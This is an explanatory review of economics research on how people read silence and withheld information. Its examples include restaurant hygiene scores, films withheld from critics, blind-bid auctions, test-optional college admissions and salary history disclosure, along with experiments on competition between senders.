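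Participants also underestimated how common high scores are. They guessed that 35 percent of inspections ended in a score above 90, but the actual share was 59 percent. A restaurant with an 88 therefore seemed to rank around the middle, when more than half of all restaurants had done better. This misjudgment may come from school, where 88 is usually a respectable mark.

These beliefs were related to what people said they would pay. On average, they said they would spend $25.54 a head at their usual restaurant if it scored 96 to 100, and $13.22 if it scored 71 to 75. Kim and Martin estimate that correct beliefs would lower the average amount by $2.87. These amounts were hypothetical, but a smaller follow-up with real incentives also found a strong link between scores and willingness to pay.

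Official explanations helped only a little. Kim and Martin showed one group how many restaurants fall into each of the city's four score ranges. Another group also saw the city's labels, from "Poor" to "Good", and its description of the health risks. The full explanation raised the average guess for restaurants scoring 71 to 75 from 33 percent to 35 percent, still far below 91. It also raised the guess for the cleanest restaurants, which was already too high. Participants saw the information only once, at the start of a survey that took about five minutes, so some may have forgotten it.

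A more prominent warning can still change what people do. For *Digitizing Disclosure* (2020), Dai and Luca worked with Yelp and the city to put hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. Purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to other restaurants. When Yelp added an alert for restaurants with poor scores, intentions fell by a further 9 percent, although the score was already on the page.

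If people misread scores this badly, an experiment that measures only how they react to silence can make this error look like a failure to see through silence. Suppose a diner sees no score and correctly concludes that it must be between 71 and 75. Going by the average guesses in Kim and Martin's survey, the diner's estimate of the chance of a high-risk violation would rise from about 20 percent, for a typical restaurant, to 33 percent. The true figures are about 24 and 91 percent. The diner's estimate rises only a fifth as much as it should, so the diner looks almost entirely naive about silence despite inferring the score range correctly.

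## Films withheld from critics before release

Film studios usually show a new film to critics before it opens, so that reviews are out by opening day and advertisements can quote them. Occasionally a studio withholds a film from critics until it opens to the public, which economists call a cold opening. Critics then review the film over its first weekend, and by Monday the website Metacritic has averaged their ratings. Researchers can therefore learn how good a withheld film was without waiting for an inspection or a disclosure law.

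Films also meet most of the conditions for unraveling. According to an earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review*, the main study of cold openings, the median film cost $35 million to make, while a screening for critics costs thousands. Studios know roughly how good a film is because they nearly always show it to test audiences. If moviegoers assumed the worst about unreviewed films, the makers of all but the very worst films would gain by showing them to critics.

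Studio executives don't seem to expect this much suspicion. Studios decide to withhold a film late, once publicity staff have seen it and expect bad reviews, according to interviews quoted in Conversable Economist's *Let Critics See the Movie in Advance* (2012). By then the studio has set the production budget and the number of theaters.

### What studios gained

Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review*, found that withheld films earned 10 to 30 percent more in the United States than comparable films that critics had reviewed in advance. Their later paper, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), covers all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 US theaters between 2000 and 2009. Studios withheld 163 of them, or 11.5 percent. The withheld films had an average Metacritic score of 30, compared with 47 for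 the whole sample, and none scored above 67.

The researchers compared the revenue of withheld and reviewed films that had the same ratings from critics and from users of the film website IMDb. They also controlled for the number of theaters, production and advertising budgets, competing releases, the stars' popularity, genre, age rating, release date, and whether the film was a sequel or adaptation.

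If moviegoers correctly guess the average quality of withheld films, withholding films from critics should bring no gain on average, as with the combined sales of unlabeled salad dressings. The next table shows the actual gains for the 1,303 films with known budgets, converted to percentages from the published coefficients.

| | 2000–2009 | 2000–2005 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of films withheld | 10% | 6% | 18% |
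| Gain on opening weekend | 23% | 6% | 35% |
| Gain in total US revenue | 34% | 13% | 47% |

The gains for 2000–2005 are not statistically significant, so the result rests mostly on the later years.

Studios never withhold acclaimed films, so comparing withheld films with all reviewed films could mislead. Brown and colleagues therefore also matched withheld films with reviewed ones that had seemed about as likely to be withheld. The matching raised the estimated gains to between 43 and 70 percent for the whole decade, again converted from the published coefficients, but the matched estimate for 2000–2005 alone was slightly negative and not statistically significant.

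The gain in total revenue is larger than the gain on opening weekend, which is odd because reviews are available from Monday and should then start to put people off. The draft suggests that people take a strong opening as a sign of quality. It found that withheld films earned about 3 percent less after opening weekend than other films with the same opening revenue, a difference that could be chance. This result fits a mistake confined to the first weekend better than the later figures do.

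### Markets where reviews had already appeared

Withheld films may earn more for reasons unrelated to missing reviews, such as a popular premise. To check, the researchers looked at British and Mexican theaters, which almost always show American films after their US release, and at home video, which comes later still. By then anyone can look up the reviews, so naive moviegoers should no longer overrate the withheld films, but a popular premise should still raise earnings.

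In the draft, which covers 856 films released from 2000 to mid-2006, withholding was associated with about 15 percent more revenue in US theaters. In Britain, in Mexico and in US video rentals, the estimates were slightly below zero and not statistically significant. This weakly supports the naive-audience explanation. The rental estimate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a gain of 10 percent or more remains possible there. The contrast was also weaker in the data for the full decade, for which Brown and colleagues report only that the gain was "less pronounced" abroad, especially in Mexico. The comparison also doesn't rule out advantages that don't carry over to other markets, such as a clever American television campaign.

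People who saw withheld films also seem to have been disappointed. IMDb users rated these films about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than films reviewed before release that critics had liked equally well. One would expect this gap if some viewers had gone only because they overestimated the film.

### Moviegoers who partly ignore the missing reviews

The researchers used two models to estimate how naive moviegoers were. In one, cursed equilibrium, moviegoers put weight χ on the average quality of all films, so they apply a share 1 − χ of the discount that a withheld film warrants.

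In the draft, the researchers first estimated a single χ for both how naive moviegoers were and how naive studios thought they were. The best value was 0, meaning no naivety, because studios withheld so few films. When the researchers then estimated χ for moviegoers alone, from the revenue of withheld films, they got 0.92. At that value, moviegoers would have applied only 8 percent of the warranted discount, expecting a withheld film to score about 46 when the average film scored 48 and the average withheld film scored 25.

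That figure probably overstates their naivety, since the same estimate implies that withholding raises revenue by about 33 percent, roughly twice the 15 percent in the draft's regressions. A rougher calculation from those regressions suggests they were much less naive. Each additional Metacritic point went with 2.1 percent more revenue, so a 15 percent gain corresponds to overrating a film by about 7 points. Someone who ignored the missing reviews would have overrated it by 23. By this calculation, they would have made about 0.7 of the warranted discount, similar to the shares in the number game.

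### Moviegoers who reason a few steps

The other model is the cognitive hierarchy, which is related to the level-k model that Benndorf and colleagues used to explain incomplete unraveling. In this model, each person assumes that everyone else reasons fewer steps than they do. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2013), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, report that such models often predict people's first responses to a game better than equilibrium does.

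The 2013 study ranks films by quality from 0 to 100, with an average of 50. A moviegoer who takes no steps of reasoning assumes that a withheld film is average. One who takes a single step realizes that studios can exploit this assumption by withholding every film below 50, and so expects a quality of 25. Someone who takes two steps believes the audience is a mixture of the first two types, and expects half of that mixture's average guess. The model describes the population with one number, τ (tau), the average number of steps. The share of people who take *n* steps is τⁿe^(−τ)/*n*!, a Poisson distribution.

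For 2000–2005, the best estimate of τ for moviegoers was 1.638, which implies this audience:

| Steps of reasoning | Share of moviegoers | Quality expected of a withheld film |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 50 |
| 1 | 32% | 25 |
| 2 | 26% | 17.2 |
| 3 | 14% | 14.3 |
| 4 or more | 8% | about 13 |

Even the most careful thinkers don't expect a withheld film to be the worst possible, because they know other moviegoers are naive enough that studios gain by withholding films that are merely bad. They guess about 13, which is almost exactly the true average for withheld films in those years.

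Brown and colleagues estimated τ separately for studios, whose steps of reasoning reflect how sophisticated they think moviegoers are. The table below shows opening-weekend gains and the share of the warranted discount, which is calculated from the published figures.

| | 2000–2005 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps, moviegoers | 1.6 | 0 |
| Quality moviegoers expected | 25 | 50 |
| Actual quality of withheld films | 13 | 24 |
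| Share of the warranted discount | 0.68 | 0 |
| Average steps, studios | 100 | 5 |
| Gain the model predicts | 11% | 19% |
| Actual gain | 6% | 35% |

For comparison, the researchers fitted an equilibrium model in which moviegoers assume that every withheld film has a quality of 0 and studios withhold films only by mistake. The model predicts that withholding reduces opening revenue by 7 to 10 percent, but withholding was actually associated with a gain. This model again uses the worst-case benchmark, in which moviegoers judge withheld films more harshly than is accurate. A version in which moviegoers knew the true average quality of withheld films fitted the data much worse, presumably because studios in that version would have reason to withhold far more films than they did.

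The estimates for moviegoers are imprecise. Studios withheld only 43 of the films from the earlier period, and the estimate of 1.6 steps has a standard error of 9.9, so the data can hardly be used to distinguish a naive audience from a sophisticated one. For those years, the cognitive hierarchy model fits only slightly better than the equilibrium model. The researchers cite laboratory estimates of 1 to 2.5 steps, which are near 1.6, but this agreement is weak support because the film estimate is so uncertain.

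In the later period, the model predicts too small a gain even with its estimate as low as it can go. Moviegoers who infer nothing from the withholding would overrate the average withheld film by about 26 points, which would raise its revenue by about 19 percent, but the actual gain was 35 percent. The difference could be chance, or withheld films could have had some other advantage.

### Why studios did not withhold more

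If moviegoers expected withheld films to have a quality of 25, as estimated for 2000–2005, studios would have gained by withholding nearly every film below 25. That is about a quarter of all releases, but studios withheld only 6 percent. If moviegoers expected a quality of 50 in the later period, half of all films would have earned more without reviews, but studios withheld only 18 percent.

The model can explain this restraint only if studios overestimated how far their audience reasons. The estimate of 100 steps for studios is the highest the researchers allowed, and it means studios act as if moviegoers assume the worst. The draft used a slightly different version of the cognitive hierarchy and found the same mismatch, with 1.1 steps for moviegoers and about 8.5 for studios.

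Studios seem to have become bolder. The share of films they withheld jumped in 2006 and stayed high, and their estimated steps of reasoning fell from 100 to 5. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios noticed how well withheld films did. Moviegoers seem to have become more naive, even though they learn how good a film is every time they see one. The researchers tentatively suggest that inexperienced moviegoers keep replacing those who have learned, since a third of tickets go to people aged 12 to 24. People may also see only a few withheld films in several years, which gives them little chance to notice their mistake.

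Studios may have had other reasons not to withhold a film. Some may have overrated their own films and expected better reviews than they got. The draft tested this by assuming that moviegoers are fully rational and that studios overrate their films. In the version that fit best, studios overestimated each film's quality by 28 percent of the gap between its true quality and a perfect score. This version explained their decisions much better than a model without the optimism. Studios may also not want to annoy critics they need for their next film, and many films had little to gain from being withheld. If moviegoers expected a quality of 25, withholding a film with a quality of 20 would have added only about 4 percent to its opening revenue.

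### Other reasons withheld films might earn more

The evidence goes against the idea that withheld films earn more than their reviews predict because their audiences don't care what critics think. Comedies, thrillers and horror films made up 80 percent of the withheld films in the draft but only 54 percent of all films. If their fans go regardless of quality, a bad horror film will earn more than its reviews predict whether or not the studio withholds it. But withholding went with higher revenue in every genre except animation, where the result depended on a single film. Fans' ratings tracked critics' ratings about equally closely in every genre, and the revenue gain was the same when the researchers measured quality by fans' ratings alone. Fans who agree with critics afterward may still not read reviews beforehand, but the researchers also found no sign that revenue depended less on quality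 for withheld films.

Fans like withheld films less than critics do. This suggests that critics don't underrate these films to punish studios for shutting them out, since we would then expect fans to like the films more than critics do.

Advertising was a more serious concern in the draft, which had advertising budgets for only 12 of the 59 withheld films. The 2013 study controls for advertising and still finds a gain from withholding. Studios spent about $10 million less advertising a withheld film than a reviewed one, and the gain was smaller for heavily advertised films. Brown and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that studios withhold bad films with great trailers, because they would expect a studio to spend more on showing such a trailer, but spending is a poor measure of how good a trailer is.

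Suppose a studio has two thrillers that critics would rate equally badly, but only one has a trailer that makes people want to see it. The studio has more to lose from bad reviews of that film, so it withholds it from critics and shows them the other. The withheld film earns more, even if moviegoers are properly suspicious of missing reviews. Its audience is also more disappointed, because the trailer made it look better than it is. Neither the controls nor the matching can detect this, since both rely on what researchers can observe. The executives the researchers interviewed did not mention any such factor, but Brown and colleagues accept in their 2012 article that studios' selection of films may play a role.

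Many moviegoers may not know that a film has no reviews. The draft argues against this explanation. If people were missing reviews altogether, they would be as disappointed by bad films that critics had reviewed as by bad films withheld from critics, and they are not. But this argument does not cover people who look for a review, find none and assume they overlooked it. They would behave like the diners in Los Angeles who thought the inspector had not come yet.

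### After online ratings

Nobody appears to have repeated the revenue estimate for films released after 2009, but later data show that late reviews are still a bad sign. *Does the timing of reviews predict whether a film is any good* (Follows) covers 175,902 reviews of 10,766 films released in the United States between 2000 and 2025. Films reviewed months before release averaged in the low 70s on Metacritic, and those reviewed in the last days before release averaged in the low 60s. Part of the gap comes from film festivals, which tend to choose good films and let critics see them early.

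Studios can also get much of the benefit of a cold opening by showing critics a film and forbidding them to publish reviews until it opens. Follows gives the example of *Morbius*, a superhero film that scored 35 and whose reviews appeared practically on release. Media outlets can also choose to delay a review. Newswise's *Study Examines Media Outlets Strategic Maneuvering Behind Movie Videogame Reviews* describes research on more than 30,000 film reviews from 2011 to 2014, which found that outlets hold back negative reviews of heavily marketed films.

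Withholding can pay only if bad reviews would have kept people away, and some later evidence casts doubt on that. Nishijima, Rodrigues and Souza (2022) studied 1,239 wide releases from 1999 to 2019 and found no evidence that ratings on Rotten Tomatoes, a site that summarizes reviews, affect revenue. They compared films just above and just below a cutoff in the site's rating system. The site calls a film "Fresh" if at least 60 percent of its reviews are positive (The Ringer, 2020). A film at 59 percent doesn't get that label, but anyone who reads the percentage can see it is hardly worse than one at 61. Most withheld films are far below such a cutoff, and scathing reviews could still do them a lot of harm.

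## Where people do treat silence as bad news

Film distributors used to ask theater owners to bid for the right to show a film before seeing it, a practice known as blind bidding. Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) tested it in a laboratory in *Theories and Tests of Blind Bidding in Sealed-bid Auctions*. As bidders gained experience, they came close to judging correctly what a seller's silence meant.

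### Bidding blind

In the auctions that Eyster and Rabin reanalyzed, sellers could reveal an object's value, from 1 to 125 cents, or let four people bid without knowing it. Forsythe and colleagues found that a model in which buyers "assume the worst" predicted behavior well, but only after gradual unraveling.

Over the whole experiment, people applied 75% of the warranted discount, and those who had already played more than ten times applied 90%. As the price of hidden objects fell, sellers with middling objects had less to gain by hiding them, so the average value of hidden objects fell too.

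Repetition can produce this result even if bidders never think about the seller's motives. Suppose they first pay 63 cents for a hidden object, the average value of all objects, and in each later round pay the average value of the objects hidden in the previous round. Sellers hide any object worth less than the price.

| Round | Price of a hidden object | Objects that sellers hide | Average value of those objects |
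|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 1 to 62 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 1 to 31 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 to 15 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 to 7 | 4 |

These bidders almost reach the worst case in four rounds just by copying the last result. Real prices fell much more slowly. The fall is good evidence that bidders learned what hidden objects were worth in this market, but weaker evidence that they understood why sellers hid them. To test whether they understood, researchers could move experienced bidders to a market where objects are worth 100 to 225 cents. Bidders who understood the sellers would soon bid little more than 100 cents for a hidden object, while those who had only learned the old prices would have to learn the new ones from scratch.

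Competition between bidders could have pushed the prices of concealed objects up or down. The most optimistic bidder sets the price, so a few naive people can have a large effect. If a quarter of bidders are naive, 68 percent of groups of four will include at least one (1 − 0.75^4). But naive bidders also win most often, and the winner of a concealed object lost 8 cents on average, so naive bidders had the most chances to learn from their losses. A version with a single bidder would help separate the effect of competition from that of practice.

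### Sellers who may have nothing to reveal

Everyone in these auctions knew that the seller knew the value. King and Wallin (1991) dropped that condition in *Voluntary Disclosures When Seller Level of Information Is Unknown*, so a silent seller might have had no information. As Dye's theory predicts, sellers then no longer disclosed everything. (Their other study from that year, in which sellers had extra ways to disclose, was a separate experiment.)

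A small doubt about what sellers know can make a large difference to the correct price. Suppose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a share *u* of sellers are uninformed. Informed sellers hide any value below some threshold *x*. The silent group then consists of *u* uninformed sellers, whose objects average 1/2, and (1 − *u*)*x* informed ones, whose objects average *x*/2. A seller exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between revealing and hiding, so *x* must equal the average value in the silent group:

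*x* = [*u*/2 + (1 − *u*)*x*²/2] / [*u* + (1 − *u*)*x*].

The solution is *x* = √*u* / (1 + √*u*). The next table converts it to a scale of 0 to 125 cents.

| Share of sellers who are uninformed | Correct price for a hidden object |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 cents |
| 1% | 11 cents |
| 10% | 30 cents |
| 20% | 39 cents |
| 50% | 52 cents |

A bid of 30 cents for a hidden object is correct if one seller in ten has nothing to reveal, but far too high if every seller is informed and hides only the worst objects. The blind-bidding result is therefore strong evidence about markets in which buyers are certain that the seller is informed, but many real buyers can't be certain.

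### Colleges and missing test scores

Most selective US colleges used to require a score from the SAT, which is marked from 400 to 1600, or the ACT. When the pandemic disrupted testing in 2020, most of them made scores optional, and many have kept that policy. Admissions officers should be good at interpreting a missing score, since they read many applications and know where on each one the score would appear.

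A missing score does justify some suspicion. Chen and Jin (2025), in *Voluntary Report of Standardized Test Scores*, cite figures from the University of Texas at Austin, where 42 percent of applicants for fall 2024 submitted scores. The median SAT score was 1420 among applicants who submitted and 1160 among those who didn't. If we treat these medians as averages, the average for all applicants was about 1270. An admissions officer who knew nothing else about an applicant should therefore assume that a missing score is about 110 points below that average. Following the unraveling argument to its conclusion would mean assuming a score of 400, which is a markdown about eight times as large.

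Colleges seem to apply less than the full discount to applicants who don't submit SAT scores. Conlin and Dickert-Conlin (2017), in *Inference by college admission departments*, used data from two colleges with optional SAT policies and found that the colleges underestimated how closely not submitting a score was related to having a low one. These admissions professionals made the error that cursed equilibrium describes.

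However, a college may be lenient for reasons other than a mistaken belief. In *Voluntary disclosure and the strategic behavior of colleges*, Conlin, Dickert-Conlin and Chapman (2013) examine the criticism that colleges make scores optional to improve their rankings, since they can report an average based only on applicants who submitted scores. Suppose 60 students submitted scores that average 1400, and 40 withheld scores that average 1200. The college can report 1400, although the true average is 1320. It therefore has a reason to admit students without scores even if it correctly guesses that their scores are low.

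Colleges have also generally promised that a missing score won't hurt an applicant. An admissions office that keeps this promise will look naive in the data even if its staff suspect that the missing scores are low. Asking officers to guess the missing scores would reveal what they believe, as with shoppers and ungraded cereals.

McManus, Howell and Hurwitz (2023), in *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores*, studied 275,920 applicants to 50 colleges for entry in fall 2021. Applicants withheld their SAT scores in 56 percent of applications, but the researchers could see those scores. They divided each college's applicants into quarters by score and compared admission rates for those who disclosed and those who didn't, counting only gaps of at least 3 percentage points.

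| | Colleges that admitted withholders more often | Colleges that admitted disclosers more often |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of scores | 56% | 14% |
| Highest quarter of scores | 18% | 58% |

McManus and colleagues conclude that colleges were generally able to keep their promise not to punish silence. But the pattern they found could also arise if colleges judged silence correctly, treating a missing score as the average of all withheld scores. Applicants with very low scores would then gain by withholding them, and those with high scores would lose. The comparison also doesn't control for grades or anything else in the application.

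Applicants seem to have understood that silence is safer when it has an innocent explanation. They were less likely to disclose a low score if they lived in an area where the pandemic had cut testing more sharply. Applicants there who withheld a low score could pass for people who had no score, just as people in King and Wallin's markets could hide bad information by appearing to have none.

The meaning of a missing score also depends on the rest of the application. In Chen and Jin's laboratory experiment, participants applied to a simulated college that saw every applicant's public record but saw their private score only if they reported it. The record and the score each ran from 1 to 5 and tended to rise together. When the college judged missing scores harshly, 90 percent of participants with a score of 3 and the weakest record reported the score, compared with 21 percent of those with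 a 3 and the strongest record. A missing score may therefore hide a respectable result when the applicant's record is strong, but rarely does when it is weak.

### High scores that applicants withheld

Applicants to Dartmouth College often withheld test scores that would have helped them. *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025) examines applications from 2021 and 2022, when scores were optional and 46 percent of applicants chose not to use theirs. About a fifth of that group had sent Dartmouth their scores when they took the test and later asked the admissions office to ignore them. The office did so, but the researchers could look up the scores afterward. They compared admission rates for applicants with similar scores, as shown here for scores of 1450 to 1490.

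| | Admitted when the office used the score | Admitted when the applicant withheld it |
|---|---|---|
| Less advantaged applicants | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| First in the family to attend college | 8.1% | 2.8% |
| Not first in the family | 3.6% | 2.6% |

"Less advantaged" applicants here are those who would be the first in their family to attend college, who live in a neighborhood with below-median income, or who attend a US high school in the most disadvantaged fifth.

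These applicants misjudged how the admissions office would read their scores. A 1400 seemed too low to submit because they could find out that the median score of Dartmouth students was 1520 and that only a quarter had scored below 1440. But they had no way to know how the office compares a score with what is typical for the applicant's school and neighborhood. When Dartmouth required scores, it admitted 8.0 percent of less advantaged applicants with scores of 1400 to 1440 and only 3.8 percent of other applicants in that range. Yet once scores were optional, roughly half of applicants in that range disclosed them, whatever their background.

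Cascio, Sacerdote and colleagues (2024) estimate in an earlier report to Dartmouth's president, *Report From Working Group on the Role of Standardized Test Scores*, that 1,000 less advantaged applicants a year withheld scores above 1400. Sacerdote and colleagues estimate that disclosing a score of 1420 or more would raise this group's chance of admission by about 7 percentage points. If all 1,000 had gained that much, about 70 more of them would have got in, at a college that enrolls about 1,160 new students a year. This estimate is optimistic, because places are limited and the 1,000 figure assumes that the scores the researchers could see were typical of all withheld scores.

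Applicants who withheld a score may also have had weaker applications in other ways, in which case the comparison would overstate the benefit of disclosure. But at the 50 colleges that McManus and colleagues studied, among applicants with the same score, those with better grades were more likely to withhold it. If that was also true at Dartmouth, the comparison may understate the benefit.

The Dartmouth results don't show how skeptical the admissions officers were. Officers who drew no inference from silence and assumed an average score would also have turned down many high scorers who stayed silent. Applicants with scores below 1420 were slightly more likely to get in if they withheld them, but this would also happen if the officers judged silence correctly. As with the salad dressings, the useful comparison is between the whole silent group's actual admission rate and the rate it would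 have had if the officers had seen every score.

More advantaged applicants gained little from disclosing even high scores. Sacerdote and colleagues think officers knew these applicants' high schools and so could already judge them from their transcripts. In line with this, disclosure helped applicants more if their high school had sent ten or fewer applications over the four years studied.

### Candidates who don't state their pay

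Recruiters also have to judge candidates who leave something out. According to NBER's *How Knowledge of Salary History Affects Wage Offers and Hiring* (2022), 21 US states barred employers from asking candidates about their past pay, but candidates could still volunteer it.

Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2025), in *Salary History and Employer Demand*, had hundreds of recruiters evaluate more than 2,000 job applications, randomly varying whether the application asked about past pay and what the candidate disclosed. Recruiters took silence as a sign of lower quality and a weaker bargaining position. They offered higher salaries to candidates who disclosed higher pay. NBER reports that not disclosing lowered offers to both men and women.

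Agan and colleagues assigned silence at random, so other differences between silent and open candidates can't explain the penalty, as they might at Dartmouth. But it also means there are no real silent candidates whose pay we could compare with what recruiters assumed. The experiment therefore shows that recruiters lowered their estimates, but not whether they lowered them by the right amount.

A low past salary is also not entirely bad news to an employer. In Agan, Cowgill and Gee's 2023 draft of *Salary History and Employer Demand*, recruiters treated past pay as a stronger sign of a candidate's competing options than of their quality. Highly paid candidates who disclosed their pay got higher salary offers but fewer callbacks, because recruiters thought they were less worth hiring at that salary. A well-paid candidate who stays silent may therefore get a lower offer but have a better chance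 of receiving one.

Recruiters penalized silent women less than silent men. Agan, Cowgill and Gee's 2021 draft of *Salary History and Employer Demand* reports that recruiters correctly expected women to disclose their salaries less often, which can justify a smaller penalty. Suppose half of men and half of women earned $120,000 and the rest earned $80,000. Among men, 80 percent of the higher earners and 20 percent of the lower earners disclose. Among women, 50 percent of the higher earners and 10 percent of the lower earners do. The overall average is $100,000, but silent men earned $88,000 on average and silent women about $94,000. A recruiter should therefore lower the estimate by $12,000 for a silent man and by about $6,000 for a silent woman.

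The penalty for silence could grow if more people volunteer their pay, even where employers aren't allowed to ask about it. In *The Gender Disclosure Gap* (2024), Cowgill, Agan and Gee surveyed American workers about recent job searches in 2019 and 2021. IZA's *Do salary history bans really help level the playing field*, a summary of that research, reports that 28 percent disclosed their pay without being asked and another 47 percent would if they thought other candidates were disclosing theirs. If the best-paid workers disclosed first, those now silent would be at the 36th percentile of pay on average. If the second group also disclosed, the remaining quarter would average about the 13th percentile, so silence would suggest lower pay than it does now.

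### When people prefer a bad answer to no answer

People can also be too suspicious. In *Hiding Personal Information Reveals the Worst* (2016), John, Barasz and Norton report seven experiments on people who withhold personal information, such as drug use, poor grades or sexually transmitted diseases. Observers judged them harshly, often more harshly than people who admitted to the questionable behavior. They did the same when deciding whom to date or hire.

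Unraveling can't explain this preference. Suppose an employer asks for an applicant's lowest grade, and F is the worst possible answer. Of ten applicants who refuse to answer, six have an F, two have a D, and two have a B but consider the question intrusive. On a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A, their lowest grades average 0.8. If the average for all applicants is 2.5, the warranted discount for refusing is 1.7 points. An employer who assumes that everyone who refuses has an F applies a discount of 2.5 points, about 1.5 times the warranted amount. An employer who prefers an applicant who admits an F to one who refuses penalizes refusal even more, though the hidden grade can't be worse than an F.

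However, the employer may be judging something other than the grade. John and colleagues found that observers considered people who withheld information less trustworthy, and that these harsh judgments arose when people had chosen to withhold it. Observers may also give people credit for admitting something embarrassing. Both reactions could be reasonable if people who refuse to answer such questions lie or cheat more often, but the extra suspicion is a mistake if they simply value their privacy more. To test this, researchers would have to compare how refusers and confessors later behave when they have a chance to cheat.

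The people withholding information did not foresee this reaction. Many hid an unflattering fact when admitting it would have made a better impression. Senders in the number game, however, predicted quite accurately how receivers would react to a blank. They had to predict only the receiver's guess about a number, while someone who refuses a personal question also has to predict what others will think of the refusal.

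### Experience, visibility and direct questions

These cases differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can suggest why people become suspicious but can't settle it.

| | Experience of the receivers | How visible the silence was | Was there a direct question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind auctions | Grew over repeated rounds | Obvious | No, but sellers could reveal the value |
| Test scores | Professionals | A missing score | Colleges invited scores but did not require them |
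| Past pay | Professionals | Missing pay information | Varied at random |
| Personal facts | Did not need special experience | An evident choice to withhold | Usually |

Only the auction evidence compares more and less experienced receivers. Bidders grew more skeptical with experience, and they found out what their mistakes cost, much like receivers who got feedback in the number game. Experience without such feedback may do little. An admissions office rarely learns the score of a silent applicant it rejected, and the two colleges that Conlin and Dickert-Conlin studied still underestimated what silence meant. People can also be suspicious without experience, as the observers in the experiments by John and colleagues had no special training in judging people who withhold things.

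The silence was easy to notice in all four cases, unlike a missing label on a crowded shelf. None of the studies compares obvious silence with silence that people could overlook. John and colleagues came closest by comparing people who chose to withhold information with people who had no choice, but those groups differ more in the reason for the silence than in how noticeable it is. Making silence obvious can't be enough by itself to make people discount it fully, because receivers in the number game could hardly miss a blank message and still applied only about 60 percent of the warranted discount.

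A direct question may matter because refusing to answer looks more deliberate than not bringing a subject up. Of these studies, only the one on pay varied the question at random, though the penalty reported in its abstract is for nondisclosing candidates in general. Researchers could test this idea in the number game by letting some receivers ask for the number before the sender decides whether to report it. Senders might then report more often, so researchers would have to compare each group's guesses with the numbers its own senders hid.

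## Experiments that try to make people more skeptical

To find out what makes people more skeptical, researchers can change one condition and hold the rest constant. They can then check separately whether receivers' estimates improve, whether senders disclose more and whether receivers end up better off. These outcomes don't always occur together. For example, if every sender discloses, even a receiver who infers nothing from silence makes no mistakes.

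In the number game, feedback nearly eliminated the error, while switching roles and raising the stakes did little. Feedback worked less well when the evidence was noisy. Other researchers have tried competition between senders, discussion, realistic settings, prompts and letting the receiver choose what to check.

### Two senders who compete to be chosen

Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, had 173 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Nottingham, play the number game for 30 rounds in fixed roles and without feedback. The receiver faced one sender in one version and two in the other. When there were two senders, each had a separate number, and the receiver saw both messages side by side, guessed both numbers and then chose a preferred sender. The computer selected that sender with 75 percent probability and the other with 25 percent. Only the selected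 sender earned anything, and the receiver's pay depended on the guess about that sender's number.

Receivers earn the most when they know the number for certain, so they have a reason to choose a sender who discloses. This makes silence less attractive to senders. Suppose receivers who see a blank guess 2 half the time and 2.5 the other half. With no competitor, a sender with a 2 earns 17 points by reporting it and 27.5 on average by hiding it. With a silent competitor, a sender who reports the 2 becomes the preferred one and earns 17 points three quarters of the time, or 12.75 on average. A sender who hides it has an even chance of being selected and earns 13.75 on average. The competitor reduces the advantage of hiding a 2 from 10.5 points to 1.

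| | One sender | Two competing senders |
|---|---|---|
| 2s reported | 25% | 41% |
| 3s reported | 71% | 85% |
| 4s reported | 91% | 98% |
| Average number behind a blank | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Average guess on a blank | 2.29 | 2.23 |
| Share of the warranted discount | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The last row is calculated from the published averages. Competition significantly increased disclosure of 2s, 3s and 4s, but receivers' guesses about a blank hardly changed. Because the hidden numbers were lower on average, receivers overestimated them by 0.62 instead of 0.44.

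Receivers in Sheth's experiment made about the same guess about a blank whether or not the other sender had disclosed, though Sheth had expected that seeing a number next to the blank would make them more suspicious of it. Similarly, Farina and Leccese's receivers were no more suspicious when a sender showed one number and hid another.

Senders did not expect more suspicion either. They thought receivers would guess about 2.2 for a blank in both versions. They seem to have disclosed more because they wanted to be chosen.

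Receivers nevertheless earned significantly more under competition, mainly because they saw fewer blank messages. The share of messages left blank was 42 percent with one sender and 35 percent with two. When only one of the two senders disclosed, receivers chose that sender 97 percent of the time. We calculate from these choices that the sender who counted for payment was silent only about 24 percent of the time.

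The monetary gain was small. A receiver who guessed 2 on every blank would have lost about 14 points per blank, whether there was one sender or two. Averaged over all rounds, the loss is 5.8 points a round with one sender and a little over 3 with two, a difference of 3 or 4 pence. Sheth also compared earnings as if receivers had no say in which sender counted, and they still earned more under competition, but the difference was only marginally significant. The journal version, *Disclosure of information under competition* (Sheth, 2021), also concludes that competition makes receivers better off.

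Competition can therefore protect people who remain naive, but this depends on what senders compete on. Sheth's senders could compete only by disclosing. By contrast, Sheth cites a 2005 study by Jin, which found that American health insurers in more competitive areas became less likely to disclose their quality through the main accreditation body. Sheth suggests that insurers could compete on price instead, or rely on a local reputation.

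### When competition lowers buyers' guard

Competition may not help when buyers still have to interpret what sellers disclose. *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition* (Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, 2025) studied sellers who chose which evidence about a product to show to buyers, who then bid for it. Buyers only partly allowed for this selection. Competition made sellers disclose more, but buyers did not benefit overall because it also made them more naive.

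Suppose a product is worth 500. A seller without competitors shows evidence that averages 600, and buyers subtract 60, so they bid 540, which is 40 too much. Under competition, the seller shows more of the weaker evidence, and the average falls to 560. If buyers now subtract only 20, they still bid 540.

Penczynski and colleagues traced the change in buyers' behavior to the experimenters just calling the situation competitive instead of monopolistic. They compare this to the Peltzman effect, in which people take more risks when they feel safer, as drivers might when they wear seat belts. If the researchers are right, a firm could make customers less careful just by stressing how much competition it faces.

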